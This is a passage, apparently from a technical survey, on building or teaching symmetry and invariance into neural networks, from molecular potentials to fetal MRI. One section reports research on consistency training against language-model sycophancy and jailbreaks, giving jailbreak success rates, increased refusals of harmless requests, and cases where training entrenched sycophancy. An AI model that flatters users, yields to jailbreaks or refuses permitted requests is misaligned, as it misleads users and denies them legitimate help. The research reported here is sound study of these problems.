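These methods do not detect which parts of a prompt are interchangeable. In Set-Based Prompting, three special markers show where the set begins and ends and where each new option starts. Set-LLM likewise needs input already divided into ordinary text and sets. If a user types a question and its options as plain text, Set-LLM gives every word its usual position, and the guarantee does not apply.

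Marking the options is easy for an automated judge, because the program that writes the prompt can record where each answer begins and ends. In an ordinary conversation, a person or another program would have to find the options, and a mistake would remove the guarantee or apply it to the wrong text. McIlroy-Young and colleagues also suggest attaching other information to tokens, such as how much authority an instruction has.

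Marking parts as interchangeable also assumes that their order doesn't matter to the task, which can be wrong. The option "both of the above" changes its meaning when it moves, and the steps of a recipe have to stay in order. Labeling options with letters or numbers also ties them to their order, because "C" goes to whichever option is third. McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that numbering the options improved accuracy but removed the guarantee that order wouldn't affect the answer. A system can avoid labels in the input by having the model choose the text of an option and then looking up its letter.

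The engineer must be able to change the model's attention mask and positions, and McIlroy-Young and colleagues had to write separate code for each family of models. A customer who can only send text to a company's model cannot make these changes, but can still run the model on every order of the options and take a vote among the answers.

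## Teaching an invariance through training data

Constrained layers and wrappers require an engineer to change the network or the code around it. Data augmentation, or training on transformed copies of the examples, only requires a program that can transform an example, and it works with any architecture. Some prominent systems have switched from built-in symmetry to augmentation. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, had rotational symmetry built into its architecture, while AlphaFold 3 learns it from augmented data, as Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* Theory supports using augmentation to learn more from the same data. It also shows that the average of infinitely many networks trained with augmentation is exactly symmetric, but it doesn't guarantee this for a single trained network.

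### Augmentation and consistency penalties

A training step with augmentation works as follows:

1. Take a small batch of examples.
2. For each example, draw a transformation g at random, with every transformation in the group equally likely.
3. Apply g to the input. If the output should transform too, apply g to the correct answer, so that a rotated molecule comes with rotated forces.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the error on the transformed batch.

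Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2020), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, show that this procedure minimizes an orbit-averaged loss. If L(θ, x) is the error of a network with weights θ on the example x, the new loss is

L̄(θ, x) = average over g of L(θ, g·x).

The gradient at each step is a noisy but unbiased estimate of the gradient of L̄.

An engineer can also penalize inconsistent outputs directly by adding a term such as λ·(f(g·x) − f(x))² to the loss. This term doesn't use the correct answer, so it also works on unlabelled inputs. It can't replace the ordinary loss, because a network that gives the same output for every input has zero penalty.

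With squared error, augmentation already includes a penalty of this kind. If the correct answer y is the same for the whole orbit, and f̄(x) is the network's average output over the orbit, then

average of (f(g·x) − y)² = (f̄(x) − y)² + average of (f(g·x) − f̄(x))².

The last term is the variance of the outputs over the orbit. A separate penalty gives this term more weight.

A little asymmetry can survive training because removing it may barely reduce the loss. For readings of 20 and 22 degrees, the thermometer model with weights 0.503 and 0.497 answers 20.994 or 21.006, depending on the order. If the true temperature is 21.2, the squared error of the average answer is 0.04. The asymmetry adds 0.000036 to the mean loss over the two orders, which is less than 0.1% of the total.

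### Why transformed copies help

Chen and colleagues explain the benefit of augmentation as a reduction in variance. Let q(X) be any number that the training program computes from a random example X, such as one component of the gradient. It varies from example to example, and some of this noise ends up in the trained weights. If X and g·X are equally likely, then q(g·X) has the same variance as q(X), and that variance splits into two parts:

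Var q(X) = Var q̄(X) + E[Var_g q(g·X)].

Here q̄ is the average of q over the orbit, and Var_g is the variance over random transformations of one example. Using q̄ instead of q removes the second part.

Suppose each thermometer has an independent error with variance σ². The first reading alone estimates the room's temperature with variance σ². Averaging over both orders gives (a + b)/2, which has variance σ²/2. The half it removes came from the arbitrary choice of which reading to put first.

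For the trained weights, Chen and colleagues derive the saving as the number of examples n grows. Augmentation lowers the expected squared error of the weights by about

(1/n)·tr(V⁻¹·C·V⁻¹),

where C is the average covariance of the gradient over an orbit and V is the curvature of the loss at the best weights. The formula assumes that the data are exactly symmetric, that the number of weights stays fixed as n grows, and that the loss is smooth enough and has one clearly best setting of the weights. Large networks rarely meet the last condition, since exchanging two hidden units usually gives a different setting with the same loss.

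If the data are only approximately symmetric, augmentation also shifts the weights towards the wrong target. This bias does not shrink as n grows, but the reduction in variance does, so with enough data a slightly wrong augmentation does more harm than good. Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026), in *The Geometry of Invariant Learning*, relate this trade-off to the group's diameter, the farthest that any transformation can move an input. In their bounds, a larger diameter makes the trained model depend less on individual examples but moves the augmented data further from the real data.

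These results concern accuracy. They would hold even if the trained network were not invariant.

### The average of many networks can be exactly symmetric

An ensemble averages the outputs of several networks that have the same architecture but start from different random weights. Gerken and Kessel (2024) proved in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* that an ensemble of infinitely wide networks is exactly equivariant if it trains on every transformed copy of its examples. The equivariance holds at every stage of training and for every input, including inputs unlike the training data.

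The earlier proof covers finite groups and an idealized form of training with infinitely small steps. *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (Nordenfors and Flinth, 2024) extends the result to networks of any width, to infinite groups such as all rotations, and to ordinary training on randomly transformed batches.

The thermometer model is enough to show the idea. Swapping the readings has the same effect as swapping the weights:

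f(b, a; w₁, w₂) = f(a, b; w₂, w₁).

Suppose the starting weights (0.8, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8) are equally likely. Swapping the weights does not change the augmented loss, so if training moves (0.8, 0.1) to (0.503, 0.497), it moves (0.1, 0.8) to (0.497, 0.503). With random batches, every run has an equally likely mirror image in which each swap is reversed. The two weights therefore have the same average over all runs, and the average output does not depend on the order of the readings.

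The theorem of Nordenfors and Flinth requires that:

- the group is compact, which includes all finite groups and all rotations but not unlimited shifts in space;
- the nonlinear functions in the network are equivariant, and transforming an output together with its correct answer does not change the loss;
- the random transformations are uniform over the group;
- the distribution of the starting weights is symmetric, as it is for the usual independent normal distributions in many architectures;
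- transforming the weights of an allowed layer always gives another allowed layer.

The last condition can fail when a convolution filter has weights only in an asymmetric set of positions, because rotating the filter by 90 degrees puts some weights where the architecture does not allow any. Nordenfors and Flinth prove that, in their example, no choice of how the hidden layers transform makes the condition hold.

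The theorem applies to the average over all possible runs, but a real ensemble has finitely many. The remaining error typically shrinks with the square root of the number of networks, so if single networks typically have a gap of 6 degrees when a sensor fails, an average of 100 networks will typically have a gap of about 0.6 degrees. An engineer who needs exact symmetry under the four quarter-turns would do better to train one network and average its outputs over the group, which takes four passes.

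In *Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026), Dong, Flinth and Gerken avoid training many networks by using a Bayesian network. Such a network stores a probability distribution over its weights, often as a mean and a variance for each one, and averages its predictions over weights drawn from that distribution. They prove that if the distribution starts out symmetric, gradient descent on fully augmented data keeps it symmetric at every step, and the average prediction is exactly equivariant.

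The proof assumes a finite group and a symmetric prior, the distribution representing belief about the weights before any data. It also assumes that transforming the weights preserves volume, and that the stored distribution belongs to an exponential family (such as independent normal distributions) that the group maps to itself by orthogonal matrices. For the thermometers, the two weights must start with the same mean and variance. Giving each mean its own random starting value, as in ordinary training, would break this condition.

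Predictions again use a finite sample, here T draws of the weights. Dong and colleagues bound the resulting equivariance error by a term proportional to 1/√T, so halving the term takes four times as many draws. They also tested three ways of making the distribution more symmetric during training, and one, orbit expansion, improved both equivariance and overall performance in image classification.

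### A single network can move away from symmetry

The theory is less favourable for a single network. *Optimization Dynamics of Equivariant and Augmented Neural Networks* (Nordenfors, Ohlsson and Flinth, 2023) compares training a network with constrained layers to training the same network on augmented data without those constraints. Among symmetric weights, both methods have the same stationary points, where the gradient is zero and training stops. But a point that is stable with constrained layers can be unstable with augmentation, so that even a tiny asymmetry in the weights grows.

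To see how, write s = w₁ + w₂ and d = w₁ − w₂ for a network with two weights that the group exchanges, and suppose the augmented loss is

R = (s − 1)² + (d² − 1)².

Replacing d with −d leaves the loss unchanged, as the symmetry requires. Constrained training keeps d = 0 and settles at s = 1, where R = 1. This point is also stationary in unconstrained training, but any small nonzero d grows until it reaches 1 or −1, where R = 0. Half of all random starts end at each value, so an ensemble would average over both.

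An asymmetric network may fit a symmetric task better than a symmetric network of the same size. For a convex loss, averaging the asymmetric network's outputs over the group's transformations of the input would do at least as well, but a single network of the same size may be unable to compute that average.

The analysis assumes a compact group, equivariant nonlinearities, an invariant loss and infinitely small training steps on all the transformed data. It also requires a compatibility condition: projecting a set of weights onto the allowed layers and then onto the equivariant ones must give the same result as projecting in the opposite order. Under a further condition on how the program represents the weights, a network that starts exactly symmetric stays symmetric, but random starting weights are almost never exactly symmetric. The theorem allows for instability but doesn't establish how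 often it occurs, so experiments are needed to measure the size of the problem.

### Networks learn rotation quickly

Experiments on molecules are encouraging. In *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance* (2025), Shen, Nowara and colleagues measured how much of a network's loss comes from imperfect symmetry. They ran the network on several random rotations of each molecule and rotated each output back. The variance of the results is the part of the squared error that comes from asymmetry, by the same formula as for the thermometers.

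They tested three unconstrained networks: EScAIP, which predicts forces on atoms; Proteína, which generates protein structures from random noise; and VoxMol, which removes noise from 3D images of molecules. In each case asymmetry accounted for 2% or less of the loss within 1,000 to 10,000 training steps. For forces, the share fell to 0.1%. With 950,000 training examples, this happened a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data.

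Shen and colleagues attribute the speed to the shape of the loss. The part that comes from asymmetry has a much smoother surface than the rest, with a condition number about 1,000 times lower, so gradient descent reduces it easily.

Asymmetry's share of the error did not always stay low. In one standard run on forces, it rose from 0.1% to 0.3% because the asymmetry stopped improving while the rest of the error kept falling. With only 500 or 5,000 examples, the asymmetry itself kept growing during training. In Proteína, which removes noise in stages, the share after a million training steps ranged from 0.04% at the noisiest stage to about 6% near the end of denoising.

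Someone choosing a network by its average accuracy may find a 2% penalty worth accepting for a faster architecture. But they can infer little from that figure about the worst case, such as the thermometer model's 6-degree gap when a sensor fails.

Santos-Escriche and colleagues studied how transformers represent learned symmetries. They trained a small transformer to classify 3D shapes from lists of points, using a limited number of transformed copies of each shape. The model learned shifts, rotations and changes of scale most easily, combinations of these less easily, and transformations that distort angles, such as shearing, least easily.

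For rotations, they traced the invariance to the attention scores. Without position encodings, the score between points x_i and x_j has the form x_iᵀ·B·x_j, where B comes from the learned weights. If B is a multiple of the identity matrix, the score is proportional to the inner product of the two points, which doesn't change when both are rotated together. The attention weights can be exactly invariant under a slightly weaker condition, because adding a constant to all of one point's scores doesn't change its weights. After training with 16 rotated copies per shape, the attention weights on new shapes hardly changed under rotation. Training had brought B close to satisfying a constraint that an engineer could have imposed, but the architecture doesn't enforce it.

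### When the data cover only part of the group

The theorems assume that training uses the whole group. Real data may cover only some orientations, and no uniform distribution exists over unlimited shifts or changes of scale. Wang (2026), in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, trained networks to predict how a scene changes after an action, using a limited range of orientations and no augmentation. In two dimensions, an ordinary network's error in the worst unseen orientations was 12.7 times its error in the orientations it was trained on. In three dimensions, it was 17.2 times. An equivariant network had a ratio of 1.00, which the proof of equivariance guarantees.

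Augmentation over the whole group reduced the ordinary network's ratio to between 1.06 and 1.46. These were small experiments run on a laptop, and the equivariant network was no more accurate than the ordinary one on familiar orientations. In three dimensions, the equivariant network's error was a mediocre 0.43 in every orientation, where 1 is the error from predicting no change.

Training data that covers only some of the transformations in a group is sometimes enough. Santos-Escriche and colleagues trained networks on small transformations and tested them on larger ones. Their transformer stayed largely invariant, while a Deep Sets network trained on small shifts did little better than guessing on large ones. Both networks had the same kind of training data, so the difference came from the architecture. An engineer who cannot cover the whole group in training would have to test the network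 on the missing transformations.

### Consistency training for language models

Some of the invariances people want from language models don't correspond to a convenient group of transformations. A model should give the same answer to a factual question whether or not the user says "I think it's B". Changing the answer to match is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. A model should also refuse a dangerous request even when the user wraps it in a role-playing story, which is a kind of jailbreak. No one can list all the possible additions like these, and a program that reliably removed them would be hard to write, but developers can still train on examples.

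Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced a method with three steps:

1. Ask the model a question without any cue and save its reasoning and answer.
2. Add a cue to the question, such as a user's suggestion that a randomly chosen option is right.
3. Fine-tune the model to give the saved response to the question with the cue.

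The method, called BCT, needs no correct answers because the model supplies its own targets. Chua and colleagues applied it to GPT-3.5-Turbo with about 10,000 such pairs and measured how much more often a cue made the model choose a particular wrong option. For the kind of cue used in training, this effect fell from 23 percentage points to 3, a reduction of 86%. Across eight other biases, it fell from 43 to 27 on average. Training on the model's own answers without any cues lowered that average only to 38.

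One of the eight was sensitivity to the order of two answers the model had to compare. The model changed its verdict 51% of the time before training and 49% after. Chua and colleagues suggest that BCT teaches a model to ignore a piece of text, but here there is no such text to ignore. Changing the positions and the attention mask removes this sensitivity completely.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared BCT with a penalty on the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. Their method, ACT, minimizes

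average over l and t of ‖h_{l,t}(wrapped prompt; θ) − h_{l,t}(clean prompt; θ₀)‖²,

where h_{l,t} holds the activations at layer l and token t, θ₀ is the model before training, and t runs over the tokens that both prompts share at the end. The table gives their results for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Test | Before training | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisted a user's wrong suggestion | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |
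| ClearHarm jailbreaks that succeeded | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |
| WildguardTest jailbreaks that succeeded | 47.2% | 8.4% | 24.0% |
| Answered harmless XSTest requests | 89.5% | 77.9% | 81.4% |
| Answered harmless WildJailbreak requests | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% |

BCT blocked far more jailbreaks than ACT, but it also made the model refuse more harmless requests. Those requests were chosen to look harmful, so the effect on ordinary users should be smaller, and Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless examples to the training data would reduce these refusals. An attacker needs only one successful jailbreak, and about 31 of the 1,068 ClearHarm attacks (2.9%) still worked after BCT.

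### Consistency with what?

Both methods treat the model's response to the clean prompt as the standard. Irpan and colleagues therefore kept only jailbreak examples in which the model had refused the clean request. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested what happens when the model already misbehaves. Africa and Mani fine-tuned models to have particular faults and then applied seven kinds of consistency training.

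In models that had learned to cheat, ACT reduced the rate of cheating by 55.2 percentage points and BCT by 48.5. In models that had learned to be sycophantic, ACT raised the rate of sycophancy by 18.8 points and BCT by 10.0, though BCT's increase was not statistically significant. These models' own answers were often sycophantic, so training reinforced the sycophancy. Averaged over the methods, the increase was large in a base model but close to zero in a version already trained to follow instructions, which is closer to what the public uses.

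In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) raise a different problem, which is that a user's suggestion is sometimes right. They trained two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, on the same questions with four methods: BCT, ACT, attention-pattern matching and rate matching. Rate matching, introduced in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026), rewards the model for choosing the suggested option about as often with the cue as without it.

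All four methods made the models follow wrong suggestions less often, but they reduced the influence of correct suggestions by about as much. Invariance requires this, because a model that ignores suggestions cannot use the correct ones. If developers want a model to accept good suggestions and reject bad ones, invariance to suggestions is the wrong goal, just as invariance to half-turns is wrong for a model that must tell sixes from nines.

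*Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026) describes an alternative that rewards correct answers and makes the cues right half the time, so the model gains nothing by following or avoiding them. A model trained only on wrong cues did worse when the cue was right, while the mixed training gave balanced results.

The effect of consistency training also depended on where the cue appeared. Gupta and colleagues placed every training cue before the question. When they moved the cue to the end of the prompt, ACT and the attention-matching method removed less than a tenth of the models' tendency to follow wrong suggestions. Training BCT with cues in four positions made it work for cues at the end too, but in Llama this change halved the benefit for cues at the front. Rate matching in Llama depended least on position.

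A few attention heads, which are parts of the attention layers, carry information from the cue to the answer. Resetting these heads to their values for the prompt without a cue corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors that cues caused, compared with at most 12% for randomly chosen heads. Cues therefore still affected the answer through these heads after training.

Later training can weaken the effect further. After 125 steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions, the Gemma models lost 19% to 45% of their improvement on the trained cue. The original model also became more likely to follow cues after the same fine-tuning, which may explain most of the loss.

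## Comparing accuracy and cost as models grow

An engineer who doesn't need a guarantee may still want built-in symmetry if it makes a model more accurate or reduces the compute needed to train it. It usually does when data is limited. With tens of millions of examples, the best interatomic potentials with and without built-in rotational symmetry are now about equally accurate, so the choice between them depends mostly on how much compute each needs.

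### The case for leaving symmetry out

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that, in the long run, general methods that use more computation tend to outperform methods with human knowledge built in. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh describe how researchers apply this argument to symmetry, reasoning that a large enough model can learn the structure on its own, so building it in brings no lasting advantage.

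The best-known example is AlphaFold 3, which replaced the built-in symmetry of AlphaFold 2 with data augmentation. Chaitanya Joshi writes in *Equivariance is dead, long live equivariance?* that AlphaFold 3's simpler transformer is easier to scale up and extends naturally from proteins to complexes that contain other molecules.

Joshi gives two reasons why this worked. The first is that graphics processors (GPUs) are very fast at the large, dense matrix multiplications in a transformer and much slower at the scattered operations between neighbouring atoms in most equivariant networks. A transformer can therefore train for many more steps on the same budget.

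The other reason is that AlphaFold 3's task can tolerate broken symmetry. AlphaFold 3 is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in stages until a structure remains. If it turns two rotated copies of the same noise into different structures, both may be realistic. But two rotated copies of a molecule have the same energy, so an interatomic potential that gives them different energies is wrong about at least one. Joshi therefore expects built-in symmetry to stay useful for simulation but become less useful for generation. Joshi also reports a reply from Erik Bekkers, whose laboratory found that equivariant diffusion models scaled better than unconstrained ones with the same number of weights.

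### Colliding objects

Brehmer and colleagues compared the two approaches on a simulated physics problem with an exact symmetry and practically unlimited data. In each scene, 3 to 10 rigid objects, whose surfaces are made of small triangles, fall and collide. A network receives the positions of all the triangles at two moments and predicts them at a third. If the scene and the direction of gravity rotate together, the correct answer rotates too.

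They trained a standard transformer and the equivariant Geometric Algebra Transformer. Both ignored the order of the triangles and moved each object as a rigid body, so the main difference was the symmetry under rotations, reflections and shifts. The training budgets ranged from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single steps of arithmetic. At each budget they tried several model sizes. The lowest error for a budget of C operations closely followed a power law:

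- standard transformer: 1.03 / C^0.268
- equivariant transformer: 0.14 / C^0.236

The equivariant model had about half the standard model's error at every compute budget. By these formulas, the standard model's error is 2.3 times the equivariant model's at 10¹⁶ operations and 1.8 times at 10¹⁹. The two exponents agree within their margins of error, so the experiment does not show whether this advantage shrinks as models grow.

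The standard transformer needs about 13 times as much compute (2^(1/0.268)) to halve its error. But this figure is based on a theoretical count of operations. Brehmer and colleagues found that real training time differed tenfold between some models with equal counts, and a difference that large would cancel most of the 13-fold reduction in compute.

A second experiment fixed the compute budget at 10¹⁸ operations and varied the number of distinct triangles in the training data from 2 million to 200 billion. The equivariant model's lead was much larger with less data. Data augmentation closed this gap when the standard transformer trained on a small dataset thousands of times. When it trained on each example only once, augmentation made no difference, and the equivariant model stayed ahead.

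These results come from one task and two architectures, and the largest budget was about a millionth of that used for the largest language models of 2024.

### Molecules and steeper power laws

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found that the advantage of built-in symmetry grows with scale. They trained four kinds of interatomic potential on 34 million molecules, using each molecule once, and fitted the error to a power law proportional to C^−γ, where C is training compute. All four are message-passing networks, which repeatedly update each atom's features using those of its neighbours. The last column of the table is calculated from γ.

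| Architecture | Treatment of rotations | γ | Extra compute needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | no constraint | 0.142 | 132 times |
| EGNN | features that rotate as vectors | 0.173 | 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | invariant distances and angles | 0.255 | 15 times |
| eSEN | features of higher rotation order | 0.403 | 5.6 times |

Measuring training time on identical GPUs instead of counting operations gave the same ranking. Raising the highest rotation order within eSEN from 2 to 4 also improved the exponent. This is better evidence that the geometric features themselves help, because the four networks differ in more than their symmetry.

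A penalty did not give the same benefit. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained the plain network with an extra loss term for its errors on five randomly rotated copies of each molecule. The exponent for compute did not change, but each step needed six times as much computation. They also trained on 1% of the data for 100 passes. In that experiment, augmentation prevented overfitting and restored the plain network's exponent of about 0.14, but its gap to eSEN kept growing with compute.

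*Scaling Laws for Neural Material Models* (Trikha, Chu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar difference on crystals. As the number of training examples D grew, the error of an equivariant network fell as D^−0.242 and that of a transformer as D^−0.052. This is weak evidence, because there were too few transformer runs to establish a trend. The transformer also received each atom's position in the input list, which has no physical meaning.

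Asymmetric outputs probably explain little of these gaps. When Shen and colleagues trained an unconstrained network to predict forces, asymmetry soon made up only about 0.1% of its loss. Equivariant networks must therefore get most of their accuracy advantage in other ways, perhaps because their features represent directions well or because they use each weight many times.

### Unconstrained models that keep up

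Other studies have trained transformers that come close to the accuracy of equivariant potentials without any constraint on rotations. *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Graph Priors* (Kreiman, Bai and colleagues, 2025) used the architecture of the language model Llama 2 with almost no changes. A billion-weight version was trained on 4 million molecules from Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25), a large collection of quantum-chemistry calculations. With about the same training compute as a small eSEN model of 6 million weights, the transformer had a lower energy error (118 meV against 130 meV) but a higher force error. It was also faster, taking 17 milliseconds for a system of 100 atoms, while eSEN took 26.

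In *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance*, Elhag, Raja and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer called TransIP with a penalty on its internal features. A small second network takes a molecule's features and a rotation, and predicts the features of the rotated molecule. The penalty is the squared error of this prediction. The table shows results for models trained on the same 4 million molecules.

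| Model | Rotational symmetry | Energy error (meV per atom) | Force error (meV/Å) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransIP, large | learned | 1.60 | 14.7 |
| Transformer of Kreiman and colleagues | learned | – | 18.4 |
| eSEN, small | built in | 2.19 | 13.0 |
| eSEN, medium | built in | 1.32 | 6.8 |
| GemNet-OC | built in | 1.13 | 9.0 |

The two transformers have lower energy errors than the small eSEN but higher force errors. The medium eSEN has less than half the force error of either. TransIP's advantage is speed, since even its large version processes about 25,000 atoms per second, compared with 15,000 for the small eSEN.

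The strongest evidence for unconstrained models comes from Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*. They scaled up PET, a network that applies a transformer to the neighbourhood of each atom, to 730 million weights. On Matbench Discovery, a benchmark for finding stable materials, PET scored 0.924 on a measure that combines missed and false discoveries, and the best equivariant model, eSEN, scored 0.925. PET also had the lowest error on thermal conductivity, at 0.119, against 0.125 for the equivariant network NequIP and 0.170 for eSEN. These results use an average over a grid of rotations, but the averaging significantly affected only one measure, the accuracy of the predicted structures.

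On SPICE, a dataset of drug-like molecules and protein fragments, a smaller PET had a lower energy error than eSEN in all seven test groups and a lower force error in five. PET trained for three times as many passes over the data, but Bigi and colleagues infer from the models' running speeds that the total training compute was about equal.

Equivariant models have also become faster. *Fast and Accurate Equivariant Foundation Models for Atomistic Simulation* (Kavanagh, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how rewriting the slowest operations and using lower numerical precision where it did no harm made training 5 to 10 times faster. Training on more than 100 million structures now takes about 100 to 750 GPU-hours. The largest NequIP model, with 32 million weights, matched eSEN's overall score on Matbench Discovery and ran about ten times faster. Its thermal conductivity error of 0.129 was close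 to PET's.

When Kavanagh and colleagues increased their training data from 10.5 million to 113 million structures, accuracy in finding stable materials barely improved, because the added structures contained no new chemistry. The largest errors were in compounds of metals such as vanadium and chromium, and other models trained on the same data showed a similar pattern. For these compounds, better data would probably help more than adding or removing a symmetry constraint.

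Researchers still disagree about which approach is better. A June 2026 overview, *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models*, calls the choice "still an ongoing debate". In October 2026, Bigi, Domina and colleagues wrote in *Overcoming the limitations of body-ordered potentials for atomistic machine learning* that recent evidence suggests unconstrained models can be very competitive when data are plentiful, without losing stability or the ability to generalize.

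### Why the studies disagree

Much of the conflict comes from which models each study compared. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's unconstrained model was a plain message-passing network that got worse as they added layers. They had tried ordinary transformers but found them unstable at larger sizes. Kreiman and colleagues compared a billion-parameter transformer with the small version of eSEN. Bigi and colleagues compared PET with the leading open models on a public benchmark, so their result depends less on a weak baseline.

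Comparisons with augmentation have the same problem. After five passes over the data, the medium TransIP had a force error of 74 meV/Å, compared with 368 meV/Å for the same transformer with augmentation alone. But the augmented transformers got worse as they got larger, which suggests they had not trained properly. Kreiman and colleagues also used augmentation, but trained for much longer and reached a force error of 18.4 meV/Å.

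Pretraining also matters. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh left out denoising pretraining, in which a model first learns to remove random noise from atomic positions, although Orb, a successful unconstrained potential, relies on it. Kreiman and colleagues pretrained their transformer for 10 passes over the data and then fine-tuned it for 60. BIFOLD's *Rethinking AI architecture for molecular simulations* describes another unconstrained transformer, MD-ET, that did well on several benchmarks after pretraining on about 30 million structures.

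Which model looks more efficient can also depend on how compute is measured. Kreiman and colleagues' transformer has more than 150 times as many weights as the small eSEN, yet it runs faster because GPUs and their software handle its operations efficiently. An equivariant network may need few FLOPs but still run slowly until someone writes better code for it. Comparing running times is more useful to someone choosing a model, but the results can go out of date within a year.

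Finally, low errors on energies and forces do not ensure good simulations. *On the Theoretical Limits of Learning Unconstrained Interatomic Potentials* (2026) proves that a smooth potential can have extremely small errors on both and still produce the wrong distribution of molecular shapes. One of the ways this can happen also applies to networks with built-in rotational symmetry, so the result is not an argument for that constraint. The proof covers worst cases and does not establish how common they are.

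### How many examples a symmetry is worth

Behrooz Tahmasebi and Stefanie Jegelka calculated in 2023 how much an invariance reduces the data needed for kernel regression, a method that predicts from an input's similarity to the training examples. For a finite group, building in the invariance helps as much as multiplying the number of examples by the size of the group. With the four quarter-turns, 1,000 images are as useful as 4,000 would be without the invariance.

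For a continuous group, the main saving comes from reducing the number of dimensions in the problem. The reduction looks small for molecules, since the positions of 30 atoms take 90 numbers and rotations account for only three of those dimensions. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh point out that this does not seem enough to explain the large change in their exponents, and they call for a theory that does.

Bigi and colleagues estimate the opposite quantity, which is how many transformed copies a network would need in order to learn each symmetry. They assume that the energy can change noticeably when an atom moves by 0.1 Å. An atom 4 Å from the centre of its neighbourhood can lie anywhere on a sphere, which gives

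4π·(4 Å)² / (0.1 Å)² ≈ 20,000 orientations.

This figure counts only the directions of one atom. Also counting rotations about that direction, in steps of the same size, would raise it to about 5 million. A large dataset can reach either number because it already contains similar groups of atoms in many orientations.

Invariance to reordering is far harder to learn. Thirty neighbours have 30! ≈ 2.7 × 10³² possible orders, and no dataset could cover a meaningful share of them. Shifts in open space are unlimited. Mirror reflection, by contrast, needs only one extra copy of each training example.

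These numbers are why even models called "unconstrained" have built-in symmetry under reordering. PET, TransIP, the transformer of Kreiman and colleagues and the standard transformer of Brehmer and colleagues all have it, and leave only rotations, and sometimes shifts and reflections, to training.

### A small dataset outside chemistry

Medical imaging datasets are often too small for a model to learn a symmetry well. A fetal MRI scan is a stack of flat slices, and if the fetus's head moves between slices, the stack has gaps. Ouyang (2026) explains in *Why teaching AI about symmetry could make prenatal diagnosis more reliable* that these gaps can cause a doctor to miss an abnormality.

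*Equivariant Symmetry-Aware Head Pose Estimation for Fetal MRI* (Muthukrishnan, Gagoski and colleagues, 2025) presents E(3)-Pose, a network designed to help the scanner follow the fetal head. Before each slice, the scanner takes a quick, coarse 3D image. The network uses this image to estimate the head's position and orientation, so the scanner can adjust the next slice. The part that estimates orientation uses rotation-equivariant convolutions.

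The researchers trained one version of the network on research scans from 114 volunteers and another on a public dataset from 148. They tested both on 1,210 quick scans, like those the scanner would take in practice, from nine other volunteers. For comparison, they replaced the equivariant convolutions with ordinary ones.

| Training data | Average error with equivariant convolutions | Average error with ordinary convolutions |
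|---|---|---|
| Research scans | 9.4° | 18.0° |
| Public dataset, less like the test scans | 13.9° | 80.2° |

Networks without built-in rotational symmetry performed worse than those with it, even when trained on randomly rotated scans. The gap was largest when the training scans looked least like the test scans. Rotational symmetry does not cover blur or noise, so the theory does not guarantee this result. Muthukrishnan and colleagues attribute the gap to less overfitting in the symmetric networks.

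The equivariant network still needed augmentation for changes outside its symmetry group. Each slice leaves a dark band in the next 3D image, so the researchers added simulated bands to the training scans. Without the simulated bands, the network's error rose from 9.4° to 16.2°.

E(3)-Pose also assumes that the left and right sides of the head look alike, which is only approximately true. The assumption improved accuracy on ordinary scans and still worked on scans with small simulated lesions. It failed when the simulated lesions were the size of large tumours (40 to 70 mm), and a version without the assumption did better on those scans.

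### A decision rule

1. **Check that the symmetry is exact.** If some transformations change the correct answer, use a smaller group or add the missing quantity, such as the direction of gravity, as an input. If the symmetry holds only approximately, test the cases that break it, as with the tumours.
2. **If someone needs a guarantee, build the symmetry in.** Constrain the layers, or average over the whole group if it is small. High accuracy in an unconstrained model is no substitute, however much data it trained on.
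3. **Without that requirement, look at the size of the group.** Build in reorderings of long lists and unlimited shifts, because training cannot cover them. For a few quarter-turns or a reflection, augmentation or averaging is usually enough.
4. **For rotations, look at the data.** With a few hundred or a few thousand examples, or if the inputs in use will differ from the training data, start with an equivariant network. Augmentation may close the gap, but only a test on realistic inputs can confirm it.
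5. **With millions of examples, compare real costs.** Train a well-tuned model of each kind for the same number of GPU-hours, then compare accuracy and running speed on the actual task. If there is time for only one, choose the kind that already has fast code and a good pretrained model.

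## Testing whether a finished model has the property

Engineers need to test a finished model even if they have a proof of invariance, because the proof applies to a formula rather than to the program that implements it. The program rounds its numbers, stores images as pixels, and may contain bugs or extra layers that the proof doesn't cover.

Rounding alone can break a property that holds in exact arithmetic. The function x/(|x| + 1), which some networks use between layers, never decreases as x grows if it is computed exactly. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* gives a counterexample in 32-bit arithmetic, where the program returns 0.9375 for x = 15 but 0.93749994 for x ≈ 15.000003. Automatic tools for proving programs correct do not yet solve this problem. On 912 pieces of neural network code, eight such tools gave a correct verdict 11% of the time on average,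 a wrong one 3% of the time, and no verdict in the remaining cases.

### Equivariance error

To measure how far a model departs from a symmetry, transform the input, run the model and undo the transformation on the output. An equivariant model gives the same result for every transformation. Let f̄(x) be the average of these results over the group. The equivariance error at x is their spread around it:

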